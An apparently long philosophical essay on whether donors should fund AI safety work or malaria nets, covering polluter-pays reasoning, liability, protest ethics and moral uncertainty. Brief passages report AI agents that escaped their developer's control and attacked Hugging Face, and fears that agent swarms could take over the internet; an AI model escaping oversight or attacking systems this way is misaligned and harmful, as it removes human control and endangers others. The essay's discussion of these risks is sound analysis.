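Kugelberg and Stemplowska find two problems with Murphy's view. Adults arrive at the pond at different times, so it is arbitrary to pick one moment to fix the shares. And if one adult has already saved all ten children, it would be absurd if the other nine still owed a rescue each. If a person's duty shrinks when others do more, it is hard to see why it can't grow when they do less.

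In *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, Finley (2023) argues that the unfairness comes from the people who walk away, not from a principle requiring others to step in. Those who walk away wrong both the people they don't save and the rescuer who has to do their work. Suppose six children are drowning and three swimmers should save two each. Smith and Jones do nothing, so the third swimmer saves three, the most she can. Jones says that she would still have saved three if he had helped, so he added nothing to her burden. Smith can say the same. Finley replies that each man's inaction still pushed toward an unfair division, just as each vote for a candidate pushes toward a win even when the margin is thousands. The same reply would apply to a company that refuses to pay for safety because its rivals don't pay either.

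Anja Karnein, whose view Finley shares, thinks this unfairness doesn't weaken the duty to step in, but counts against the people who defaulted when we decide what compensation they owe. Horton disagrees, and thinks the unfairness can weigh against the duty once the sacrifice passes a certain level.

The AI case differs from the pond case because the developers created the danger. If a man pushes a child into a pond and refuses to get his clothes wet to save her, a passer-by isn't excused from rescuing her just because the man ought to do it. The man's wrongdoing doesn't weaken the child's claim to be rescued, and it hardly strengthens it, as the case of the two cliffs suggested.

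So although developers ought to pay, that doesn't cancel anyone's claim on the donor. Premise 5 of the argument from rescue fails as a general rule, though its practical point about replaced spending still holds. On the assumed figures, the donor should still buy nets, because they save 200 lives and the grant saves at most 100. But a donor who believes her million would save 8,000 lives can't refuse to make the grant only because a company should have paid.

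Some philosophers worry about incentives instead. L. J. Cohen feared that people would stop contributing if they knew that more conscientious people would make up the difference. Naima Chahboun's *Perverse Incentives in Justice Theory* treats slack-taking, or doing what others have failed to do, as a game of chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve but both would rather swerve than crash. A company and a donor might each want the other to pay for a safety test, though both would rather pay than risk a catastrophe. The company has the advantage, because the donor has already shown how much she worries about a catastrophe.

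The donor can reduce this problem by paying in ways that don't relieve the company of its responsibility to pay. For accidents, the OECD's 1989 rules similarly let the authorities carry out urgent pollution control themselves and charge the operator. Under the same rules, a lack of laws on fees shouldn't stop the authorities from meeting their responsibilities. A donor can't charge a company, but she can pay for the work now and campaign for a law that makes companies pay for it later.

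Miller thinks no one may force people to do the share that others leave undone, while Stemplowska, in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*, defends an enforceable duty to do so in the case of refugees. A reader of Richard's post *Fair shares and others responsibilities* (2008) suggested that fair shares make sense for laws, which can't take every circumstance into account, but much less sense for a person's moral duty to help. That seems right for AI safety. A government should collect the money from developers before it taxes everyone else, but a private donor can't make developers pay and has to act on what they will actually do.

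### Which work donors should leave to companies

A company has its own reasons to pay for some safety work, because it loses money if its chatbot leaks customers' data or a competitor steals its model. Donors should leave such work to the company, because *c* is likely to be high. Companies have much less reason to pay for people who might tell them to stop.

| Work | Would the company pay anyway? | Who should pay |
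|---|---|---|
| Testing its own models before release | Mostly | The company |
| Protecting its models from theft | Yes, at least against ordinary thieves | The company |
| Making its own models follow instructions | Yes, since customers want this | The company |
| Research that every developer could use | Only partly, since rivals benefit too | Companies jointly, then governments and donors |
| Audits by outsiders | Rarely, if the auditor is strict | Companies, through a fee that someone else controls |
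| Policy research and campaigns for regulation | Not if the rules would cost it money | Donors |

It is hardest to decide who should pay for research that every developer could use. The OECD allowed subsidies for experiments with new pollution controls, since polluters can't be charged for a filter that nobody has invented yet. The same reasoning supports grants for new ways to detect whether a model is deceiving its users. But safety research can also help a developer sell its products, as training with human feedback helped OpenAI sell ChatGPT, whereas a better filter doesn't help a steelworks make more steel. A donor could ask whether the research would be useful to a regulator even if no company adopted it.

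AI auditors need independence, but they can have it without relying on donations. Before the financial crisis of 2008, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top ratings to many that later collapsed. The problem was that the banks could take their business elsewhere. If AI companies had to pay a fixed fee to a regulator, and the regulator chose the auditor, the companies would fund the audits without controlling them. Until such a system exists, donors have a good reason to pay. METR, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face, has relied on donations because it doesn't take payment from AI companies for evaluating their models.

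No fee could solve the problem for campaigns to restrict AI developers, because a company can't sensibly be the main funder of a campaign to restrict it, and campaigners who depended on its money would have reason to go easy on it. Of all AI safety work, donors can fund these campaigns with the least risk of subsidising a developer.

### Who pays now

AI companies rarely publish what they spend on safety, so it is hard to check whether they pay their share. Their promises to put resources into safety are worth little unless outsiders can check them. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control superintelligent AI. In May 2024, after OpenAI had disbanded the team, *Fortune* reported that the team had never received anything close to that amount.

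The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI and owns a large part of it, committed 25 billion dollars in October 2025 to curing diseases and protecting society from the risks of AI. It didn't say how it would divide the money between them or how soon it would spend it. The foundation's wealth comes from OpenAI, so using it to reduce the risks of AI roughly fits the polluter-pays principle. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so the foundation is an unsuitable source of funding for people who audit OpenAI or campaign against it.

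Philanthropists work with much smaller sums. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about 40 million dollars for technical research on AI safety, roughly a seventh of GiveWell's grant for nets in the Congo. If the OpenAI Foundation spent 1% of its commitment on the same work, that would be 250 million. Donors and developers have also jointly funded the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in October 2023. It started with a little over 10 million dollars, part of it from philanthropists including Jaan Tallinn. That is so little for four companies of that size that a donor may fairly wonder why they need her contribution.

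Taxpayers also pay for AI safety. The British government gave an initial 100 million pounds to the body that became its AI Security Institute, which tests companies' models. The OECD expected public budgets to cover most inspection, but it allowed governments to charge hazardous plants for it. A licence fee on the most advanced models would similarly charge AI developers for inspection.

Laws are starting to assign some of these costs. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require outside audits. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly audit at the developer's expense, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. An audit requirement, such as the one in Illinois's SB 315, moves the cost of checking from donors to companies, though how strict the audits are depends on who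 picks the auditor.

### Liability and insurance

A government can also make developers pay for the damage after an accident. A company that expects to pay has a reason to spend money on prevention. This works badly for the largest risks, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody would be alive to sue after human extinction.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that courts should hold developers liable for harm from dangerous AI systems even if they weren't careless. When a system causes a smaller harm in a way that could easily have been a catastrophe, he thinks the court should add punitive damages for the risk of the catastrophe. The company would then pay for that risk in advance, since an actual catastrophe might leave nobody to claim damages.

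Suppose a system has a 1 in a million chance of killing everyone and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a smaller accident that reveals the danger. At 10 million dollars a life, eight billion lives are worth 80,000 trillion dollars, so the expected loss is 80 billion. To make the company account for that loss in advance, the court would have to charge it 100 times as much after the smaller accident, or 8 trillion dollars. No AI company could pay that. If the chance of a revealing accident were 1 in 2, the charge would be 160 billion, which the richest companies might be able to pay. So the proposal works best for systems that tend to cause small accidents first, and doesn't work for a system that behaves well until it can overpower people. Courts would also have to estimate the chance of extinction, which experts disagree about.

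Weil would therefore also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer has to set a price before any accident, and it can refuse to cover a company that takes no precautions. American nuclear plants are already insured partly this way. Each operator buys private insurance, and after a serious accident all of them would contribute to a common fund, for a total of about 16 billion dollars. But the law caps their liability at roughly that amount, so the public bears the risk of anything worse. A cap at the same level for AI would leave the people at risk bearing nearly all of the 80 billion dollars in the example.

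None of these schemes needs much charity to run, but somebody has to get them through a legislature despite opposition from the companies' lobbyists. Suppose a fee on developers would raise 100 million dollars a year for independent safety work. If a donor spends 1 million dollars campaigning for the fee and raises its chance of becoming law by 1 percentage point, she adds an average of 1 million dollars a year to safety funding, which matches her donation within a year. Her donation would hardly be a subsidy to the developers, since it would help make them pay what they owe.

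## What follows for strategy if AI development is wrongful

A donor can reduce AI risk by paying for safety work herself or by campaigning to make AI developers pay for it. If she cares only about expected results, she should pick whichever removes more risk. If she also thinks AI development is a wrongful gamble, she may have reason to pick the campaign even when it removes slightly less.

### How the ranking changes

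Suppose her million could pay for any of the following, with invented figures:

- A campaign for a halt or binding limits on AI development saves 80 lives in expectation.
- Safety research with an AI company prevents 130 deaths but causes 30, because it also improves the company's product. The net gain is 100 lives.
- Research on protecting hospitals from AI-run cyberattacks saves 80 lives and neither helps nor hinders the companies.

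The company research has the highest expected score. Giving extra weight to preventing a wrong doesn't change this, since even a weight of 1.1 raises the campaign's score only to 88. Complicity has a larger effect. If deaths the donor helps to cause count *w* times as much as deaths she prevents, the company research scores 130 − 30*w*, which falls below 80 once *w* exceeds about 1.7. A weight of 2 was easy to accept for the woman who planted a bomb, and at that weight the company research scores 70 and comes last. But the donor would be an accomplice at most, so her weight may be lower. The hospital research scores 80 whichever weights are used, because it neither stops the developers' wrong nor contributes to it.

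A moral reason to campaign is not evidence that a campaign will work. A protest outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). Leading the Future, a political funding network backed by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than 75 million dollars. The donor should therefore check the figure of 80 before she worries about *w*.

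Some deontologists have no special reason to campaign. *Deontologists Shouldn't Vote*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls deontologists "quiet" if their constraints limit only their own conduct. In its example, a robot will push a man in front of a trolley if a majority votes for it. Quiet deontologists wouldn't push him themselves, but they want the best outcome, so the post argues they should abstain and let the others vote for the push. Similarly, someone who thinks building superintelligence would benefit people on average, but that nobody may do it without consent, could refuse to work on it and still have no reason to campaign against it. Most campaigners expect superintelligence to turn out badly, so this argument doesn't apply to them.

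### Alexander's deontological bars

In *What Deontological Bars?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander asks whether either strategy is off limits, however good its results. Deontological bars are hard rules that some people won't break even to improve the world, such as the rule against assassinating an elected leader, even a very bad one. A would-be assassin is probably wrong about the results. Even if he is right, far more people think they can predict such things than really can, so the only stable rule is that nobody tries.

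According to Alexander, campaigners for a pause worry that supporting AI companies is morally forbidden. He imagines two companies, one whose product would end the world nine times out of ten and another whose product would take over the world eight times out of ten. Backing the second company looks like endorsing evil. He also mentions a Twitter poll that asked people whether they would become a concentration camp guard if they expected to be 90% as brutal as the average guard. Taking the job would make the prisoners better off, but it may still be forbidden.

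People who work with AI companies worry that some kinds of mass activism may be morally off limits. To win elections, campaigners might have to ally with both Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, recruit people who just don't want a data centre nearby, and chant empty slogans. They also can't fully control who joins, and some who do may be violent.

Alexander looks for a rule that would settle both cases. "Act as if everyone would do the same" would forbid assassination, but it would also require Ukraine to disband its army. "Don't be the first to break a norm that generally works" would let Ukraine keep its army, but it would also let a blogger exaggerate a charity's benefits, since plenty of people already mislead readers online. He settles on a rule against doing anything that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm against it has broken down so badly that whoever follows it loses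 to an enemy who doesn't. He admits he can't say how much someone would have to lose before the exception applies.

He concludes that neither side is violating the norm that applies to it. Tens of thousands of people work for AI companies, so he thinks there is no longer a norm against supporting them. Mass politics is also normal, though he thinks a movement as scummy as the worst existing ones would still be bad, and suggests that a movement should perhaps be no worse than average. He notices that his reasoning about the companies would also excuse the camp guard.

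His final rule may be stricter than he thinks. Ukraine would lose to an enemy if it disarmed, but a man who turns down the guard's job loses only a salary, so the exception doesn't cover him. An engineer who turns down a job at an AI company is in the same position. The company could still claim that it would lose to careless rivals.

Some Astral Codex Ten readers rejected the comparison between the two bars. One said it equivocated between working for a company that may kill everyone and forming a coalition with unpleasant people. That objection seems right if one accepts the charge against the companies, because sharing a platform with Steve Bannon exposes nobody to a risk of death. Volunteers for PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in AI development, also denied that keeping violent people out takes much effort, but others pointed out that large protests always attract a few troublemakers.

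### Whether a bar depends on what the person believes

*Deontological bars should reference the actor's beliefs*, a reply to Alexander, argues that neither bar can apply to everyone. The bar on supporting AI companies exists only because of the harm a company might do, so on this view someone breaks it only if she believes the company is likely to cause great harm. An activist breaks the other bar only if he intends dishonest or extreme acts, or perhaps expects violence to follow. If the complaint is that someone has false beliefs about the risk, the reply recommends telling her so instead of accusing her of breaking a rule.

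One commenter objected that "thou shalt not kill" works because it is short, and that a rule with many qualifications can't hold a community together. The reply's author answered that nobody applies the commandment literally. Drivers sometimes kill people by accident, and most people read the rule as a ban on murder, which already involves intention.

The reply is right that intention matters, but a sincere belief isn't always an excuse. A hunter who shoots at a rustling bush without looking is reckless even if he is sure it hides a deer. On Lepora and Goodin's account, people are also responsible when they are at fault for not knowing, which may be true of an engineer who avoids reading about the risk. The belief condition also has the awkward result that an engineer who thinks the danger is science fiction is excused, while a safety researcher who joined the same company because she thinks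 the danger is real is condemned.

### What outsiders may do

Campaigners need no special permission to persuade people, but they have to be honest. Someone who believes the risk is 5% must not claim it is 50% to attract a larger audience. People may also refuse to work for an AI company, invest in it or buy its products, because nobody is entitled to their help.

The public can use the law to impose limits that companies have not accepted. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). The state claims that the company lost control of its agents at least 80 times and missed warnings before the attack. OpenAI can contest these allegations in court.

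Civil disobedience is harder to justify because it breaks laws that are usually fair in themselves. John Rawls thought that it should be public and nonviolent, and that protesters should accept the legal consequences and normally try legal means first. Its purpose is to make the public reconsider, not to stop the wrong by force.

### Why violence is wrong even if the charge is true

Early on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction risk from AI and reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat. Many people on social media cheered the attack, while PauseAI condemned it and all violence.

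Even if Altman is playing Russian roulette with everybody, a bystander may not use force against him as they could against a man who holds a gun to a sleeper's head. Knocking that gun away ends the danger at once, and there is no time to call the police. Defensive force must be necessary, which means that nothing milder would work, but people can still sue, vote, strike and campaign against an AI company. Attacking an executive also wouldn't remove the danger, because the company and its rivals would carry on without him.

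The force must also be proportionate to the harm it prevents. An attack that prevents nothing can't meet this condition, and a firebomb endangers innocent relatives and neighbours. High stakes justify an act only if it reduces the danger, and violence may increase the danger by making every critic of AI look like a threat.

Uncertainty also counts against attacking developers. Experts disagree widely about the size of the risk, and nobody can tell which person's work, if anyone's, would lead to a catastrophe. An attacker would stake other people's lives on his own guess without asking them. He accuses the developers of doing the same, so anyone who accepts that charge has to condemn him as well.

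Alexander's readers disagreed about whether this also rules out state force, since some campaigners want a treaty that governments could enforce with airstrikes on illegal data centres. A former prosecutor answered that he had requested thousands of arrest warrants without calling for violence. Lawful enforcement differs from private violence because a state announces its rules in advance and anyone can avoid the force by obeying them. A government would still need to show that an airstrike was necessary and proportionate.

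### Protesters who pleaded necessity

On 22 February 2025 members of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent worldwide ban, chained and locked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue on the pavement a few feet away, but prosecutors said they refused to move (CBS News, *Jury convicts protester who blocked OpenAI headquarters in San Francisco*, 2026).

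Wynd Kaufmyn, a former college teacher, became the first of them to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that her lawyer planned to plead necessity, which excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. She subpoenaed Altman, but the court quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell testified for the defence. In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn on all four counts. The Israeli news site ynet's *"First in the World"* (2026) reported that the jury wasn't persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law.

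The judge dismissed one count, interfering with a business, on free speech grounds. He sentenced her to two weeks in jail, of which she expected to serve one, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from the building, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* (2026). She said afterwards that the group would concentrate on legislators because they are the ones who can stop the companies.

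Other courts have explained why the necessity defence usually fails. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), protesters had splashed fake blood around a tax office in Arizona to oppose American policy in El Salvador. A federal appeals court held that people can never use the defence when the law they break is not the one they are protesting against. It reasoned that such protests are unlikely to prevent the harm and that protesters can always petition Congress. Juries are sometimes more sympathetic. In 2008 an English jury acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had painted on the chimney of a coal power station, after they argued that they were protecting property from climate change. The climate scientist James Hansen testified for them, much as Russell did for Kaufmyn.

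The American court's reasoning fits the blockade well, since locking a door for part of a day couldn't prevent a catastrophe. But this shows only that necessity is the wrong defence. Rawls's account of civil disobedience could still justify Kaufmyn's protest as a public appeal by someone who accepts the penalty, and she said before the trial that she was willing to accept the consequences.

### Blaming people in the industry

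Some campaigners want people to shun anyone who works on superintelligence. They argue that people who accuse a company of risking children's lives won't seem to mean it if they then have dinner with its engineers as if nothing were wrong. High salaries also help engineers ignore their doubts, and shame might counteract that. These campaigners would welcome back anyone who left and told the public what the company was doing.

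Others would condemn the work but not call the workers evil. An engineer can change his mind gradually, but he is less likely to do so among people who have already given up on him. A false accusation also seriously wrongs the accused. When one campaigner recommended moral stigma, an alignment researcher at OpenAI answered that it wouldn't work on him, and that comparisons with Nazis made him less willing to talk to critics. He has an interest in saying so, but he is also the kind of person the campaigners hoped to influence.

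Some evidence suggests that companies care what recruits think of them. Amodei says he asks new staff to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. If praise for one company can change another's behaviour, engineers who refuse jobs and say why might change it too. But this is Amodei's own account, and it concerns specific practices, not general condemnation.

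The case for blaming specific companies and people seems stronger. Campaigners can blame a company for dropping its promise to pause, or a chief executive for taking a risk he puts at 10%. An IT technician at the same company deserves much less blame, because he has much less power and may know much less.

Campaigners also have to be careful with their wording. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him, because clips had surfaced in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language.

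### Insiders who call for restraint

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow down, though he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He argued this because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

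Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, and that some readers saw the essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic sold shares to the public, while others thought its proposal didn't go nearly far enough. On 29 September Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks companies for internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (2026). It also doesn't name an auditor or a method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord* (2026).

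In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) went further, proposing laws that would require risk assessments, outside audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself. Amodei also opposed shielding companies from lawsuits, but still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. A critical reply, thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), noted that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given evaluators the full access it had promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

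Suppose several lorries are racing through a village, and one driver radios the others that they should all slow down. If he doesn't slow down until they agree, the villagers can still blame him. His message shows that he knows the danger, which makes him more responsible. But he deserves less blame than a driver who opposes any speed limit, and less still if he helps to get one passed.

Amodei is in a similar position. By backing laws that would bind his own company, he does some of what a developer who blames the race ought to do. But he objects to a pause partly because rivals would continue and partly because he thinks that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded otherwise. Those reasons need a justification that the people at risk could accept, and a promise to stop if the company changes its mind gives them no say.

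He also rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can make the risk very small by building carefully. He may be right, but that control makes developers more responsible for the risk they choose to run, and it doesn't settle who agreed to that risk.

Doubts about an insider's conduct are no reason to reject his proposals. When Elon Musk sued OpenAI, the judge pointed out that Musk was building the same technology "despite these risks", according to AP's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). That was a fair reason to question his motives, but it did not change how likely the risks he described are. If Congress held hearings on Amodei's proposals, a campaigner who thinks Amodei is doing wrong should still want him to testify.

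## Weighing deontological views when unsure which morality is right

Most of the arguments about the donor's choice assume a particular moral theory, and she isn't sure which theory is right. Consequentialists who count future people would tell her to fund AI safety, and contractualists would tell her to buy nets. Someone who believes in strict constraints might also forbid any grant that helps an AI company. Philosophers won't settle this before she has to decide, and if she waits, she is choosing to keep the million dollars for now.

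Suppose she divides her confidence among three views. A credence of 0.2 in a view means she thinks it has a 20% chance of being right. Each score in the table is an option's choiceworthiness on a view, or how strongly that view recommends it.

| Moral view | Credence | Nets | AI grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequentialism that counts future people | 0.2 | 200 | 1,000,000 |
| Consequentialism that counts only present people | 0.3 | 200 | 100 |
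| Contractualism | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0 |

The scores for the two kinds of consequentialism are expected lives saved. The figure of 1,000,000 assumes that about 80 trillion people will be born if humanity survives. The contractualist scores of 1,000 and 0 are arbitrary. Contractualists don't add up claims, so these scores show only that they prefer nets.

### Following the most probable theory

The simplest method is to act on whichever theory has the highest credence. The donor would then follow contractualism and spend everything on nets.

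MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, object that the answer depends on how people count theories. Suppose the donor splits contractualism into three versions at about 0.17 each, and the consequentialism that counts only present people into two versions at 0.15 each. The long-term view, at 0.2, is now her most probable theory, so she should fund the AI grant. But she has only divided the other theories more finely, and 80% of her credence still favours nets.

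Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman reply that two theories are versions of the same one only if a person is certain that they will never differ on what she should do. By that standard, nearly everyone divides their confidence among a great many theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord imagine a woman with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each of 98 slightly different theories that all favour the worse off. She would have to follow utilitarianism, although she is 98% sure it is wrong.

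The donor could avoid counting theories by picking the option most likely to be right, which is nets, at 0.8, but this ignores how much is at stake. Suppose someone is 51% confident that harming people is no worse than letting them come to harm, and 49% confident that it is much worse. Harming many people to spare others slightly more harm is then probably right. But most people would think it reckless, because it would do only a little good if the first view is true and would be a grave wrong if the second is.

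Sometimes the best choice has no chance of being right. In another of the book's cases, Susan must choose between three treatments and thinks it equally likely that chimpanzee welfare does or doesn't matter. The first treatment is permissible if it doesn't matter and extremely wrong if it does, and the second is the reverse. The third is slightly wrong either way. It seems clear that Susan should choose the third.

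### Maximising expected choiceworthiness

When theories' scores are comparable, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend multiplying each score by the credence in the theory, adding up the results for each option, and choosing the option with the highest total. For the donor this gives:

- Nets: 0.2 × 200 + 0.3 × 200 + 0.5 × 1,000 = 600
- AI grant: 0.2 × 1,000,000 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 200,030

They argue that people should treat moral doubt the same way as doubt about facts. In their example, Sophie is certain that she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether a chicken counts as one. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience or about what makes something a person, and it would be strange if she had to settle that before ordering dinner. Some people object that a moral theory can't have a probability of being true, since it is either necessarily true or necessarily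 false. But the same goes for the claim that the thousandth digit of pi is a 7, and someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, argue that the analogy with gambling is weaker than it looks, because a gambler can measure every outcome in dollars but rival moral theories may have no common unit. They also think that someone torn between theories should look for a good compromise rather than a good gamble. Susan's case doesn't settle this, because the third treatment is both a good compromise and a good gamble.

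Even if the donor lowered her credence in the long-term view to 1 in 1,000 and kept the other two in proportion, the AI grant would still win by about 1,040 to 700. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which a man is almost certain that he should buy malaria nets but gives a tiny credence to a religion that runs a charity for saving souls from eternal damnation. If a soul is worth enough on that religion, then by the same reasoning he has to fund the missionaries. Philosophers call this fanaticism, and MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that it may be correct, though hard to accept.

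### Why deontological views are hard to score

An absolute constraint can't be given a finite score. If killing an innocent person scored minus a million, saving a million and one lives at one point each would outweigh it, and the constraint would not be absolute. If it scores minus infinity, any credence in the constraint outweighs every finite consideration. Suppose the donor gives 1% credence to an absolute ban on complicity in AI development, and the grant has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making her complicit. The grant's expected score is then minus infinity, whatever good it might do. But buying nets probably also has some tiny chance of breaking an absolute ban, for instance because a supplier uses forced labour. Both options then score minus infinity, so their expected scores can't rank them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* lists absolute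 constraints among the things that expected utility may struggle to accommodate.

Christian Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* avoids infinite scores by using stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of moral value and more likely to reach at least one. This requires ranking outcomes from better to worse, but not assigning them numbers. Tarsney shows that, on typical deontological assumptions, a safe option dominates a risky one only when the chance that the risky one breaks a constraint exceeds a threshold, which is 0.5 in the simplest case. For example, if exactly one of two acts is wrong and all wrongs are equally bad, the better choice is the act less likely to be wrong. On this approach, a tiny chance of complicity doesn't rule out the AI grant. But Tarsney considers people who are unsure which absolutist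 theory is right, so his result doesn't tell the donor how to weigh absolutism against consequentialism.

Other deontological theories rank options but don't measure how far apart they are. For these, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord apply the Borda rule, a voting method used in some elections. An option gets a point for every option that a theory ranks below it and loses one for every option ranked above it, and the points are weighted by credence in that theory. Tarsney (2019), in *Normative uncertainty and social choice*, objects that this seems to turn rankings into numbers. It treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from second to third, which a theory that only ranks options doesn't support.

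Even theories that assign numerical values may not share a unit. Utilitarians count every extra year of life equally, while prioritarians give more weight to people who have had less. Suppose a prioritarian values a life at the square root of its length. Extending a life from 16 to 25 years then adds 9 units for the utilitarian and 1 for the prioritarian. If the two theories value this gain equally, one prioritarian unit equals 9 utilitarian units. But extending a life from 64 to 73 years adds only about 0.54 prioritarian units, so valuing that gain equally would make one prioritarian unit equal to about 17 utilitarian units. There seems to be no principled way to choose between the two rates.

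Tarsney (2018), in *Intertheoretic value comparison*, proposes comparing only theories that have enough principles in common. The donor's two kinds of consequentialism qualify because, although they differ on whether future people count, she can score the rescue of a living person as 1 under both. Contractualism differs from both on whether to add up rescues at all, so it gives her no such shared score to start from.

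Without a common unit, the ranking can depend on the scale chosen for the contractualist scores. If the donor multiplies them by 400, nets score 200,100 and beat the AI grant's 200,030. Contractualism gives no reason to score nets at 1,000 rather than 400,000. People do compare moral views informally, as when a woman says that she used to find stealing from big companies slightly wrong and now finds it outrageous. But it seems unlikely that the donor could use such comparisons to work out whether the right multiplier is 300 or 500.

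### Giving each theory an equal say

When theories have no common unit, the donor can rescale each theory's scores to have the same spread. Ted Lockhart proposed making the best option equally good on every theory and the worst option equally bad. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord give a counterexample to applying this to all possible options. Sophie has 99% credence in a utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is 10 billion lives of agony, and 1% in an absolutism that divides acts into permitted and forbidden. A murderer at her door asks where her family is. Absolutism forbids lying, so the rescaling makes a lie as bad on absolutism as 10 billion lives of agony are on utilitarianism. On this method Sophie must tell the truth, even if her credence in absolutism is only one in a hundred million.

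They prefer to equalise the variance, which is the average squared distance of a theory's scores from their mean. A theory that gives every option the same score never affects a decision, so they measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from being all equal. This distance equals the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, so theories with the same variance and credence have equal influence.

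To apply the method, the donor takes each theory's scores, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. With only two options, the one a theory ranks higher always scores 1 and the other −1, so a gap of 999,800 counts the same as a gap of 100. The result is the same as a vote weighted by the donor's credence in each theory, which nets win by 0.8 to 0.2.

This treats the two kinds of consequentialism as incomparable, although they share a unit. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord say comparable theories should go on one scale and be rescaled together. The long-term view's gap of 999,800 then takes up nearly the whole scale, so the other consequentialism has almost no influence. The result still favours nets by roughly two to one, but only because of contractualism. If the donor's credences were 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, rescaling the theories separately would still favour nets by 0.8 to 0.2,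 but rescaling the two consequentialisms together would favour the AI grant.

The result also depends on options that the donor would never choose. Suppose she could pay a militia to kill 10,000 people, which scores −10,000 on both kinds of consequentialism and −100,000 on contractualism. Compared with the militia, nets and the AI grant are almost equally good on contractualism and on consequentialism that counts only present people. On the long-term view, the AI grant is still far better than everything else. If the donor rescales each theory separately, the grant now beats nets by about 25 to 1, even though paying the militia is wrong on every view.

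MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept that their preferred version has this kind of defect, and they aren't confident in their choice. The alternative is to measure the variance over all conceivable options, which nobody could calculate. They also give each option a size, so that splitting "buy nets" into nets for two provinces makes no difference. The donor could limit the militia's influence by giving the militia option a very small size, but she would have to decide how small.

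The Borda rule handles the militia well, because every view ranks it last. It can still go wrong when the irrelevant option has some support. In the book's example, an employer gives 30% credence to a view that ranks three applicants A, B, C, another 30% to one that ranks them B, C, A, and 40% to one that ranks them C, A, B. The rule selects C, but if A withdraws, it selects B.

### Parliaments and bargains

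In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. In the donor's case, a parliament of ten would have two delegates for the long-term view, three for consequentialism that counts only present people, and five for contractualism. Newberry and Ord prefer proportional chances voting, in which an option that gets 20% of the votes has a 20% chance of winning. This gives delegates with few votes something to bargain with. According to Kaczmarek and colleagues, Newberry and Ord would object to letting a random process settle what a person may do. The donor could instead choose nets, the option with the best chance of winning.

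Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt keep the bargaining but drop the voting. They use John Nash's solution, which multiplies together each theory's gain compared with having no deal and selects the option with the largest product. A deal in which two theories gain 4 each scores 16, so it beats one in which they gain 2 and 6, which scores 12. If one theory's scores all become ten times larger, so does every product, and the same option wins. The method therefore doesn't need a common unit, and a theory doesn't get more influence just because its scores are larger numbers.

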